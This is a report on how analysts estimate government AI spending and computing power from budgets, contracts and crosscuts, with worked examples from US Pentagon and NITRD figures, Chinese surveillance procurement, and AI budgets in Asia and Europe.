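# Estimating government AI spending and computing power when it is spread across budgets or kept secret

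## What is being estimated and why it is hard to see

Governments pay for artificial intelligence (AI) by funding research, buying software and weapons, investing in companies, and building or renting data centres. Few publish complete totals for this spending or for the AI computing power they control. Analysts therefore build estimates from budget documents, contract records, research grants, military tenders, investment funds and outside counts of chips. These estimates can differ widely. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, put China's public spending on AI research and development (R&D) in 2018 at a few billion dollars, when others had suggested tens of billions a year. Much of the disagreement is about what to count.

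Acharya and Arnold note that budget documents rarely separate the AI research in a surveillance system from the platforms, communications equipment and staff pay. In 2017 the government of Shawan, a county of a little more than 200,000 people in Xinjiang, in north-western China, published a plan for a new surveillance system as part of a procurement notice, a public invitation for companies to bid. According to the online magazine ChinaFile, officials wanted 4,791 networked cameras, 70 of them with facial recognition, and a set of software platforms running across the public internet, a private video network and the police intranet. A smaller purchase in the southern town of Xiqiao combined 300 cameras suited to facial recognition with poles, lights and rented fibre-optic cable.

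Estimates of AI spending depend on which parts of a system are counted as AI. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* gives an estimated cost of 105.1 million yuan, roughly $15 million, for what appears to be the same Shawan project. An analyst who treats the whole system as AI would record that full amount, including a great deal of ordinary wiring. One who counts only the facial recognition cameras, which are 70 of the 4,791 cameras, and prices all cameras alike would record about 1.5 million yuan. That figure is missing the software and underprices the facial recognition cameras, which cost more than plain ones. Plain cameras might also count as AI spending, because any camera with good enough resolution can feed automated analysis, as ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* points out. Equipment can also become part of an AI system after it is bought. The Decoder's *China turns its aging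 camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, relaying reporting by the Financial Times, describes local authorities adding computer vision and language models to millions of old cameras, which nobody would have recorded as AI spending when they were new.

### Four choices behind every figure

Anyone who publishes an estimate of government AI spending has decided what counts as AI, which activity to count, whose money to include, and at what stage to measure the spending. Often they state only one or two of these decisions.

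The definition of AI alone can change a total severalfold. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, found $138 million of AI research in three Chinese funding programmes in 2018. They put the corresponding figures from Acharya and Arnold's institute, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at $211 million to $452 million. A large part of the gap came from the test for AI. Colvin and colleagues adapted the US government's definition, which excludes projects that belong mainly under a neighbouring heading such as robotics, while the higher figures included projects that were AI only by their own description. Most analysts use keyword classification, marking a budget line, grant or contract as AI if its text contains chosen words. The count depends heavily on which words they choose. Acharya and Arnold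 applied a strict and a generous test to the same 594 Chinese research sub-projects and counted 22 as AI under the strict test and 85 under the generous one.

Research, purchases, investments and computing power are different kinds of activity, so their sum is hard to interpret. For example, buying 4,791 cameras is not research, and the money in a Chinese guidance fund is usually not research spending either. A guidance fund is a state-backed investment fund that puts in some public money and seeks the rest from other investors. It buys stakes in companies and may get its money back, whereas a research agency does not expect a grant to be repaid.

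Deciding whose money to count is especially hard in China, where local governments pay much of the cost of national programmes. Sharp Eyes, a national campaign to extend video surveillance, received 3.1 billion yuan from the central government between 2015 and the end of 2017. ChinaFile counted more than 14.3 billion yuan in purchases that mention the campaign, made by governments at every level up to May 2020. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but counting only central money would clearly miss most of the campaign's spending. State-owned enterprises, companies in which a government holds a controlling or substantial stake, are even harder to account for. Colvin and colleagues excluded them from government spending because they saw no defensible way to decide what fraction of a company's AI budget the state had directed. That rule is reasonable for comparing research budgets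 but would be a poor one for estimating what the Chinese state could mobilise.

Spending figures can also refer to different stages of the spending process. An announcement does not commit anyone to spend the money. An appropriation is money that a legislature has authorised a government body to spend. GAO's *Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), from the audit office of the US Congress, defines it as one form of "budget authority", the legal power to enter into commitments. An obligation is money the government has legally committed, for example by signing a contract, and an outlay is money it has paid. Obligations can shrink. The US government's *Federal Spending Guide* (2023) explains that agencies "de-obligate" money when, for example, a project costs less than they expected. Potential value, also called the ceiling, is the most a contract could pay if the government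 used every option and placed every order.

A contract's announced value can far exceed the money the government has committed to it. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) announced a prototype agreement with OpenAI "with a value of $200,000,000", but listed only $1,999,998, or 1 percent, as obligated at the time of award. By the end of March 2026, the potential value in the contract record, as copied in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, was $1,999,999. Whatever the $200 million represented, an analyst who entered it as spending would have overstated the recorded commitment a hundredfold. Such gaps are fairly common. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) describes large Pentagon technology contracts that run for years, guarantee a small percentage of their value and leave the rest to options the department may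 never use.

A single comparison can get all four choices wrong. In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced an AI industry fund of 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, and commentators compared it with the US federal government's yearly spending on AI research. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) objected that the fund did not appear to be annual, to focus on research, to come from the central government or to consist of money actually paid out. It also might not all have gone to AI. They then compared the fund with China's total R&D spending, a check that anyone can repeat with other headlines. If Tianjin had spent the whole sum on research within a year, one city's AI programme would have made up about 6 percent of all Chinese R&D, including that of private companies.

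### Four ways spending disappears from view

Government AI spending is hard to find partly because some of it is spread in small amounts over many budget lines, the named items in a budget document (called program elements in US defence research). Governments sometimes produce a crosscut, an official total of one kind of spending across many agencies. But officials have to put each project in a category, and AI work ends up in several. In the US crosscut for 2020, $319.1 million of AI-focused research was listed outside the AI category, compared with $654.4 million inside it.

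Other money is embedded in something larger. In U.S. Congress' *Secure America Act* (2026), legislators gave the border agency $3.45 billion for a list of six purposes. AI appears there in one phrase, next to inspection equipment and "associated civil works"; the other purposes include aircraft and boats, surveillance technology, and general operations and maintenance. The act contains no split between them, as Biometric Update's *Congress opens $69.5 billion pipeline for border tech, biometric expansion* confirms, so the AI share could be almost anything. (Congress passed the money through reconciliation, a procedure separate from the yearly appropriations. In the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027, "mandatory funding" is money that depends on a law of this kind.)

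Such a sum can easily be reported as AI spending. A similar clause became law in 2025 with $6.168 billion attached, and the summary in ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the entire amount as being for "AI and innovative technologies". Another version of the clause, also in ETO AGORA, has separate sums for its three items. The item that names AI gets $1.08 billion out of about $4.5 billion, and that money also has to cover inspection machines and construction.

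Governments withhold the details of classified spending on purpose, though they may still publish a total that includes it. China's finance ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan of science and technology spending for 2018 and attributed 523.9 billion of it to specific items. Acharya and Arnold presumed that at least some of the remaining 308.8 billion, 37 percent of the total, went to military work, for instance by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Secrecy can also be informal. ChinaFile collected few surveillance notices from Xinjiang, although other researchers have documented surveillance there extensively, and thought it likely that officials had taken some notices down or never posted them.

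Finally, spending can be hard to see because it is off-budget. In US law, when GAO compiled its glossary, that term covered only the two Social Security trust funds and the Postal Service. Analysts of AI spending need a broader definition, which counts money as off-budget if it pays for a government purpose without passing through the budget of the body concerned. The Shawan notice, for example, listed a budget of 0 yuan because a public-private partnership was to pay the 105.1 million. In Shanghe county, in eastern China, police arranged about 1,900 facial recognition cameras through a similar partnership worth an estimated $33 million, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision to deploy 1900 cameras with face biometrics*. That partnership runs for 12 years, so the total is a poor guide to spending in any single year.

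### Precision, recall and scaling up

Reading more documents will uncover spending scattered across budgets, and sometimes off-budget spending too. It does not help with classified accounts or large programmes that have no breakdown. For these, analysts usually measure the AI share of a sample they can see and apply it to a larger total whose contents they cannot see. Acharya and Arnold did this when they applied the AI share of civilian research programmes to presumed defence research. The method's accuracy depends on two kinds of error, which an invented example can illustrate.

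Suppose a ministry publishes 100 contracts worth $200 million in all. Twenty of them are for AI, at $1 million each, so the true AI total is $20 million, or 10 percent of the spending. An analyst who cannot read every file runs a keyword search, which marks 16 contracts, 12 of them for AI. Precision, the share of marked contracts that are for AI, is 12 out of 16, or 75 percent. Recall, the share of AI contracts that the search marks, is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent.

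How much the four contracts included by mistake distort the total depends on their price. If they are training courses at $100,000 each, with "machine learning" somewhere in the syllabus, they add $0.4 million to the $12 million correctly found. If one is instead a $60 million aircraft hangar whose description mentions "AI-ready" wiring, the search returns $72.3 million, even though precision and recall, counted in contracts, are the same in both cases. Suppose the ministry also has a secret budget of $1 billion, and the analyst scales up the search result to cover it.

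| | Money marked as AI | Share of the $200m | Scaled up to $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file read correctly | $20m | 10% | $100m |
| Search with four cheap mistakes | $12.4m | 6.2% | $62m |
| Search with three cheap mistakes and the hangar | $72.3m | 36% | $362m |

If the wrongly marked contracts are cheap, the estimate comes out too low because the search missed eight AI contracts. If they include the hangar, the estimate is 3.6 times too high, and scaling up carries the whole error into the estimate for the secret budget. The most expensive marked items are therefore worth checking by hand first. Counting contracts instead of dollars would avoid the hangar problem, since 16 of 100 is 16 percent either way, but it gives a course the same weight as a hangar. Acharya and Arnold had to assume something similar, equal funding for every sub-project within a programme, because the funding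 calls gave no individual amounts. Errors can also cancel: if the four wrongly marked contracts had cost $8 million together, the search would have returned exactly $20 million while still missing two in five AI contracts, so a total that looks right is weak evidence that the method works.

Neither this nor better keywords can test the largest assumption, which is that AI makes up a similar share of the secret and published budgets. AI may be 30 percent of the secret billion if the ministry classifies AI work before routine spending such as catering, but 2 percent if most of the money buys satellites.

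### Why computing power needs its own estimate

Computing power is often measured in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion floating-point operations per second, each a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point. EFLOPS figures can be compared only if the number format is known. Scientific simulation often needs FP64, which stores each number in 64 binary digits, while AI training can use 16 (FP16) or fewer, and chips process shorter numbers much faster. By Nvidia's specifications, one H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP16 but at most 67 trillion in FP64. One EFLOPS therefore corresponds to about 1,000 H100s in FP16 and about 15,000 in FP64. Analysts often convert figures to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. China's official national total needs this conversion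 before it can be compared with a count of American chips. The conversion still ignores memory, networking and how much of the day the machines sit idle.

Money is a poor guide to any of this. Spending is a flow, so much a year, while chips are a stock. A ministry that buys 1,000 of them shows a large outlay once and perhaps only electricity and repairs the year after, with the same 1,000 chips in both years. A ministry with a bigger AI budget may spend it all on salaries and own none. (Even the salaries may go missing: US contract data leave out the pay of federal employees but include contractors' fees, so moving the same job in-house makes it vanish.)

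Spending can also be a poor measure of how much AI an agency uses. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys centrally for the US government, reports that its discounted AI agreements widened access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion. In 2026 it announced another agreement with OpenAI, due to start that October, that halves the price of usage and requires no minimum order. Under such terms, an agency could double its AI use without spending more, and the chips would belong to someone else. Anyone estimating government computing power therefore has to decide whether to count rented capacity, and can't settle that from a budget total.

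## US budget documents: official AI totals and line-by-line counts

The US government publishes an official total for AI research across its agencies, and the Pentagon publishes separate and much larger totals for AI and autonomous systems. Both come with enough supporting tables for an outsider to take them apart. (Years here are US fiscal years, which run from October to September and take their name from the year in which they end, so FY2027 began on October 1, 2026.)

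### The research crosscut

The research total comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme, or NITRD, which Congress created in 1991 to coordinate computing research across agencies. Agencies sort their computing research into subject categories, such as robotics, cybersecurity and data management, and report the amount in each. AI has had its own category since the FY2020 request. Agencies count each dollar in only one category, so the categories can be added together without double counting.

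That rule keeps a lot of AI research out of the AI category, because a project belongs there only if no other category principally covers it. NITRD says on its website that general methods for machine vision go under AI, but robots go under robotics. It also counts a brain-inspired chip designed for neural networks as AI, but general research on brain-inspired computing as high-capability computing. To make up for this, agencies also estimate how much of the money in the other categories supports AI, and NITRD adds that to the AI category to get its AI total.

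The FY2020 request for civilian AI research was $973.5 million, as reported by MeriTalk. Of this, $654.4 million was in the AI category and $319.1 million, about a third, was outside it. The share outside the category was higher at some agencies. The Department of Energy's Office of Science requested $119.5 million for AI research, of which $71 million was in the AI category, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). The remaining 40 percent or so was in two categories for supercomputing. The $973.5 million total covered only civilian agencies because, according to NITRD, figures for the Pentagon and its research agency DARPA "were not available".

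The newest edition, NITRD (2026), came out in May 2026 and includes Pentagon research.

| AI research, $ million | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the AI category | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| In other categories | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

The FY2026 total is almost three times the FY2020 one, partly because its coverage is wider. The Pentagon's research offices and DARPA account for $636 million of the FY2026 figure. Without them, the total is about $2.19 billion, or 2.2 times the FY2020 request.

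The drop of a third between FY2025 and FY2026 is also partly an effect of what the columns hold. The FY2026 column is what the President asked for in May 2025, while the FY2025 column is an estimate based on what Congress appropriated, and NITRD notes that agencies tend to end up investing more than they requested in high-priority fields. The original FY2025 request, as NITRD published it, was $3.32 billion. Against that figure the FY2026 request is 15 percent lower, not 33 percent. (Even this comparison is shaky, since NITRD describes the older figures as nondefence but lists several Pentagon offices in the accompanying chart.)

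Figures for past years also change. NITRD's earlier total for FY2024 was $2.98 billion, plus $36 million in supplemental funds, but its 2026 edition gives $3.91 billion. An analyst who combines editions into a time series could mistake this 30 percent revision for growth.

### How agencies estimate the AI share

The AI money in other categories, $989 million, makes up 35 percent of the FY2026 total and is the less reliable part. Much of it seems to have been estimated with fixed percentages rather than counted. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied $576 million, more than all other agencies together. In NITRD's tables, NIH attributed 40.3 percent of its data management research to AI in FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026, although its budget for that research fell from $1,323 million to $802 million between FY2025 and FY2026. Its AI share was also the same in all three years for research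 on human-computer interaction (37.7 percent) and computing infrastructure (24.3 percent). Shares of real research portfolios rarely stay this constant, so NIH probably worked them out once and applied them to every year. If so, the crosscut cannot show whether AI is becoming more important within each of those categories.

Other agencies seem to follow different rules. In their FY2026 requests for data management research, the health research agency ARPA-H counted all $42.3 million as AI, the National Science Foundation counted 30 percent, and the Pentagon's research offices counted 11 percent. DARPA reported no AI outside the AI category, though it requested just over $1 billion for electronics research and $196 million for cybersecurity. Some of these differences must reflect real differences in the research, but a share of exactly 0 or 100 percent suggests that an agency made one decision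 for a whole portfolio.

The total is still usable despite these problems. If NIH's shares were a third too high or too low, the FY2026 figure would change by about $190 million, or 7 percent. The crosscut's limited coverage is a larger problem. It leaves out AI that agencies buy rather than research. The tables also give no separate figures for the National Security Agency and the research agency IARPA, two intelligence bodies that take part in the programme. For the research that agencies do report, $1.8 billion is a sensible minimum for FY2026 and $2.8 billion is a fair central estimate.

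### The Pentagon's AI totals

The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in FY2024 and a similar amount in FY2025. For FY2027 it requested $58.5 billion. Most of the increase would fund a plan to build computing infrastructure, but the labels have also changed from year to year.

The figure in circulation for FY2026 was $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy". The *Defense Budget Overview* (2025), from the Pentagon's comptroller (its chief budget officer), instead describes the money as funding for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" in the air, on land and at sea, a description that does not mention AI. About $9.4 billion of it, or 70 percent, was for aerial drones. Some drones use AI to navigate or find targets, but a person can fly a remotely operated one without any. The figure also leaves out AI unrelated to vehicles, such as software for analysing intelligence. It is therefore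 best treated as a drone budget, and is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the Pentagon's AI spending that year.

The FY2027 request has a total for AI itself, or nearly so. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) (the Pentagon adopted this second name in September 2025) lists $58.5 billion for AI and "Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control", an effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. It includes:

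- $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure
- $6.8 billion to put AI into existing platforms, systems and workflows
- $2.3 billion for two command systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network
- $2.2 billion for AI research and development

These items add up to $57.3 billion, leaving $1.2 billion unexplained. Later in the same document, the comptroller describes the entire $58.5 billion as "investment in AI", without mentioning command and control. The difference is small because the two command systems make up only 4 percent of the total. It would matter more to someone comparing the base budget with earlier years.

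The $46.0 billion is the sum of three budget lines in an attachment to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reported the largest, $29.5 billion, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request...* covered the smallest, $4.2 billion. Both figures are correct, but a reader who thought the stories described separate programmes and added $4.2, $29.5, $46.0 and $58.5 billion would get $138.2 billion, more than twice the real request.

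| FY2027 request | What the money is for | How it fits with the others |
|---|---|---|
| $58.5bn | AI and joint command and control | Contains the next four rows |
| $46.0bn | Sovereign AI infrastructure | Sum of the next three rows, all mandatory |
| $29.5bn | Equipment bought by the Office of the Secretary | Part of the $46.0bn |
| $12.3bn | Operations at the Defense Information Systems Agency | Part of the $46.0bn |
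| $4.2bn | Equipment bought by the same agency | Part of the $46.0bn |
| $54.6bn | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Listed separately from AI; $53.6bn mandatory, $1.0bn base |
| $54.0bn | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | Shares $39.2bn with the warfare group |

The plan combines government-owned supercomputers with commercial capacity for peak demand, and pays for some facilities that contractors would own and run. The Department of War lists the intelligence agencies among the infrastructure's users, so adding an estimate of secret intelligence spending on computing to the $46.0 billion may count some spending twice.

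### Drones and other autonomous systems

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would receive nearly all its money through an initiative called Drone Dominance. The Department of War divides the initiative's $53.6 billion of mandatory funding into five parts. The largest is $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, followed by $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for a logistics network with leased sites and thousands of containers. Another $4.3 billion is for personnel, exercises and upkeep. The remaining $4.5 billion, or 8 percent of the request, is for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together. It is the only part that is mainly about autonomy as a technology. Many of the drones would carry AI too, but counting the full $53.6 billion as AI spending would overstate the total because it includes items such as containers and leases.

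Two other totals overlap with this one. The $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems includes all of the Drone Dominance money except the part for defences against drones. Removing that overlap leaves $14.8 billion. The label is the same as in FY2026, so the two years can be compared. The full figure is four times the earlier $13.4 billion, but the $14.8 billion outside Drone Dominance is only 10 percent higher.

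The comptroller's slides, the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), give another total, "over $74B" for drones and counter-drone technology. This is the sum of the $53.6 billion and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. By coincidence, the longer *Overview* also gives $20.6 billion as its total for counter-drone systems, and $14.4 billion of that comes from Drone Dominance. Adding this second $20.6 billion to the $53.6 billion counts the $14.4 billion twice.

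### Base budget, mandatory funding and what Congress has enacted

All $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure is mandatory funding, so it depends on a separate reconciliation law. That leaves at most $12.5 billion of the Pentagon's $58.5 billion AI total to come from yearly appropriations, also called the base or discretionary budget. The figure may be lower, because the Department of War also asked for $2.4 billion in mandatory funding for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and $500 million for a set of fast-moving AI projects. If both are part of the $58.5 billion, the base budget holds no more than $9.6 billion for AI and joint command and control. That would still be more than five times the FY2024 figure for AI, though some of the difference comes from including command systems.

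As of September 3, 2026, Congress had enacted none of the requested funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the House had passed a defence authorisation bill, which sets policy and approves programmes but does not provide the money. A Senate committee had approved its own version, and a House committee had approved an appropriations bill. All three bills include the $1.0 billion in base funding that the Pentagon requested for the autonomous warfare group. None includes money for the AI arsenal, because the Pentagon requested no base funding for it.

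Some legislators supported another reconciliation law for defence, but others objected. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, told Air Force officials in April 2026 that priorities belonged in the base budget or a supplemental request. An analyst needs to check that Congress has passed such a law, and that it still includes the AI item, before counting the $46.0 billion as money the Pentagon can spend.

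Even then, the money could be hard to follow. The 2025 reconciliation law provided about $152 billion for national defence, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it lacked the usual explanatory statement tying each provision to budget lines. Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, said that mandatory funding would also give the department more flexibility about when to obligate the money. The comptroller describes both the AI arsenal and Drone Dominance as multi-year investments. If the Pentagon spread $46.0 billion evenly over four years, for example, it would commit $11.5 billion a year, so comparing the whole request with one earlier year exaggerates the rise.

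### Reading the budget line by line

Official totals depend on the labels that officials choose, so some analysts read the budget lines themselves. In 2020, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of the Pentagon's FY2020 research budget books, which describe the work in each programme element as well as giving its title and cost. The researchers focused on science and technology, the earlier stages of military research, and identified work related to autonomy or AI. They also looked at what the work was for, including unmanned vehicles, information processing, decision support and targeting. They found almost 800 research components related to autonomy and fewer than 300 related to AI. Autonomy therefore accounted for most of the components long before the phrase "AI and autonomy" was applied to a $13.4 billion drone budget.

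Reading the descriptions takes far longer than searching titles, but the FY2027 request shows why it is necessary. The Department of War's attachment names both the initiative that each sum belongs to and the budget line that would receive it. The initiatives have clear names, such as "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure". The lines often do not:

| AI initiative | Amount | Title of the budget line |
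|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $29.5bn | Major Equipment, OSD |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $12.3bn | Defense Information Systems Agency |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $4.2bn | Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4bn | Multi-Domain Joint Operations (MDJO) |
| AI pace-setting projects | $0.5bn | Alpha-1 Development Activities |

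A search of line titles for "artificial intelligence" would find $4.2 billion of this $48.9 billion, or 9 percent. A search for the letters "AI" would find no more of it and would also pick up a false match, a $576 million line called "Acquisition Integration and Interoperability (AI2)", which is part of an effort to modernise Pentagon purchasing.

Searches can also overcount AI spending. Deltek, a company that sells market information to government contractors, counted $20.9 billion of AI-related money in the Pentagon's FY2025 budget, almost the same as in FY2024. The official AI figure for FY2024 was about $1.8 billion. Deltek's count was more than eleven times as high, mainly because it included the full budgets of programmes that contain some AI. The two figures would be consistent if AI made up 8.6 percent of the money in those programmes on average.

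Whether 8.6 percent is plausible can be tested with the research crosscut, where the Pentagon's offices report both the full size of each category and the AI part of it. These are NITRD's estimates for FY2025, without DARPA:

| Pentagon research category, FY2025 | Total, $m | AI part, $m | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 429.9 | 429.9 | 100% |
| Communication networks | 370.8 | 45.0 | 12% |
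| Robotics and autonomous systems | 287.2 | 3.0 | 1% |
| Computing infrastructure and applications | 267.7 | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| Data management | 212.0 | 13.8 | 7% |
| Four other categories with some AI | 454.5 | 38.4 | 8% |
| All categories with some AI | 2,022.1 | 530.5 | 26% |

Counting the full amount of every category that includes some AI would give $2.02 billion instead of $531 million, or 3.8 times as much. The error is much larger outside the AI category, where AI makes up only about 6 percent of the money. Applying these shares to Deltek's $20.9 billion gives $5.5 billion if its programmes have the same mix as the whole table, and $1.3 billion if they are all like the categories outside AI. The official $1.8 billion lies between the two, so whole-programme counting could explain most of the gap, and possibly all of it. The test is rough because these categories cover only computing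 research, and the AI share may be quite different in weapons that are close to production.

Deltek's method makes sense for its customers, who sell AI and want to know which programmes might buy from them and how large those programmes are. But $20.9 billion is far too high as an estimate of AI spending. The official figure may well be too low, because it depends on programme offices recognising and reporting the AI inside larger systems. A range of $2 billion to $5 billion for FY2025, excluding classified work, seems more reasonable than either.

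The table is also relevant to the FY2026 drone figure. The Pentagon's own research offices attributed only 1 percent of their work on robotics and autonomous systems to AI. The true share is probably higher, because an office that has already filed a project under robotics has little reason to work out its AI content. Even so, the 1 percent figure is hard to reconcile with counting every dollar for autonomous systems as AI spending.

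### The Pentagon's list of AI projects

A complete list of AI projects, with the budget line for each, would remove much of this guesswork. Congress asked the Pentagon for one, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office then in charge of military AI, began to compile it. In two 2022 reports, GAO found that the inventory included at least 685 AI projects as of April 2021 but left out classified work, and that the Pentagon had no overall plan for what the finished list required and by when. The number of projects, like a count of contracts, is little help in estimating spending.

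Later that year a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the centre's work. The budget documents have since become more informative in one respect, because the attachment to the FY2027 mandatory request links each initiative to an account and a line, including the $12.3 billion in operating funds for AI infrastructure. Counts of research and procurement usually miss operating funds. The Congressional Research Service, for example, leaves operating funds and classified funding out of its weapons tables, and gives $29.5 billion for the AI arsenal, compared with the Pentagon's total of $46.0 billion.

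Some budget lines have published amounts but classified details. The $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence is publicly described as funding that "will accelerate disruptive capabilities", with details "available at a higher classification". An outsider can add the sum to a total but cannot check that it pays for AI. Drone Dominance has a similar note. For other programmes, the cost or even the existence is secret.

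### Relabelling

When leaders favour AI, officials have a reason to describe their projects as AI. A programme manager may find it easier to get money for a database if it is described as "AI-ready". Researchers applying for grants have the same incentive. NITRD says spending in priority fields exceeds requests partly because "more proposals are submitted and funded" that support those priorities. Some of those proposals will be for new work, and some for work that the same people would have done anyway under another name.

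The crosscut has some hints that agencies are relabelling other computing research as AI, but no sign that they are doing so on a large scale. The Department of Homeland Security counted 66 percent of its cybersecurity research as AI in FY2024 and FY2025, then 84 percent in the FY2026 request. The department may have changed its research or only how it describes it. Across all agencies, AI made up 35 percent of the computing research in NITRD's tables in FY2024 and 36 percent in each of the next two years. Large-scale relabelling should have raised that share more. NIH's fixed percentages hold the share steady, but without NIH it still rises only from 32 to 34 percent.

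This check works only for research. In the rest of the Pentagon's budget, an analyst has to follow individual lines over several years. If a line keeps the same number and a similar budget but has a new description full of AI terms, existing work has probably been relabelled. An entirely new line is better evidence of new activity. The $4.2 billion line for sovereign AI infrastructure counts as new, since Defence Blog found no funding for it in FY2025 or FY2026.

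However, some of the spending in a new budget line may not be new. To justify the request, the Department of War complains of "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of AI chips that its offices have bought one at a time. Those purchases went through other budget lines, often without AI in the title. If the Pentagon now buys the same kind of equipment centrally, some of the apparent growth in AI spending will be money that earlier budgets recorded under those other lines.

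## Official AI budgets in Europe, Asia and the Gulf

Outside the US and China, most official totals for AI spending are plans. Some governments add up AI projects across ministries each year, much as the US does in its research crosscut. Others set money aside for a single programme, or announce a target that also counts private investment.

| Official figure | Who applies the AI label | What it measures | Private money included? | Change in 2025 and 2026 |
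|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI budget | Central government, across ministries | One year's plan | No | 3.3tn won in 2025; 10.1tn requested for 2026 |
| Japan's chip and AI budget | Industry ministry | One year's plan | No | Rose almost fourfold to 1.23tn yen in FY2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Cabinet, for one programme | Five-year plan | No | Yearly budget halved to 10bn rupees in FY2026–27 |
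| UK AI action plan | Central government | Multi-year plan | No | £2bn promised in June 2025 |
| EU's InvestAI | European Commission | Target | Yes, three-quarters | €200bn announced in February 2025 |
| France's AI strategy, phase two | Strategy's coordinators | Plan, later audited | Only in the headline | €289m paid by June 2025 |

### Yearly budgets and multi-year programmes

South Korea comes closest to having a yearly national AI budget. In November 2025 President Lee Jae-myung asked the National Assembly for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for 2026, three times the previous year's figure. Of this, 7.5 trillion won was for training people and building infrastructure, and 2.6 trillion was for introducing AI in industry, daily life and public services. The request is therefore much broader than the US total for AI research. It leaves out most of a separate 150 trillion won fund for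 AI and other strategic industries. The government expected private finance to provide half of that fund.

Japan's industry ministry budgets for AI and semiconductors together. Of the 1.23 trillion yen for both in FY2026, about 387 billion, less than a third, was for AI models, data and robotics. Part of the increase in this combined budget reflects a change in budgeting, because the ministry had paid for much of its earlier chip support through supplementary budgets.

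A dedicated programme is easier to track because it has its own budget line. India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) for the five-year IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The finance ministry budgeted 5.5 billion rupees for the first year and 20 billion for the second, but later cut those estimates to 1.7 billion and 8 billion. Expected spending over the two years was therefore 9.7 billion rupees, or 9 percent of the approved total.

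In the UK, some of the money announced for computing was never budgeted. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, and said that its predecessor had never allocated the money. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer, so an analyst who adds up announcements would count that machine twice.

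### EU targets and what auditors could trace

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set targets for combined public and private investment in AI of €20 billion in total for 2018–2020 and €20 billion a year over the following decade. From the EU budget, it promised €1.5 billion for AI research and innovation in 2018–2020 and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

The European Court of Auditors reported in *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) that the Commission had no documented assessment to justify the €20 billion targets and had not specified how to measure them. The auditors also could not trace what national governments were supposed to contribute. Of the 20 national authorities that answered their survey, only nine had multi-year targets for public AI spending.

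They could trace EU grants only by running their own search of project titles for terms such as "machine learning" and "deep learning". The €1.4 billion they found for 2018–2020 was close to the target and included €0.2 billion for recipients outside the EU. For 2021 and 2022 they again found €1.4 billion, which was €0.6 billion short of the target. They blamed the shortfall mainly on the late start of a new research programme.

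These amounts are for signed grants, so they are obligations rather than outlays. If the title search found only 70 percent of the AI money and included no other spending by mistake, the true figure for 2021–2022 would be €2.0 billion and the Commission would have met its target. The evidence is stronger for individual programmes. For example, the 2018 plan included €1.5 billion for facilities where companies can test AI products, but the Commission had committed €110.8 million by the time of the audit.

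The auditors recommended a common system for tagging AI money across the whole EU budget. The Commission rejected the idea because of the cost and burden (Warso and Keseru, 2026, *From Frameworks to Factories*). National governments backed the Commission in November 2024, though the Council of the EU, where they meet, agreed that AI spending needs measurable targets, provided that they add no burden. EU bodies therefore still use different labels. Staff who run the research database classify projects with machine learning and check the results by hand. The EU's payments database labels some money as AI only because one programme has a budget line with that name, and the regional development funds have no code for AI at all.

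In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, with a target ten times as large, €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission said it would add the other €50 billion. The plan includes a €20 billion facility for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 or more advanced AI chips each. Warso and Keseru found that the facility still had no final legal or financial structure in June 2026.

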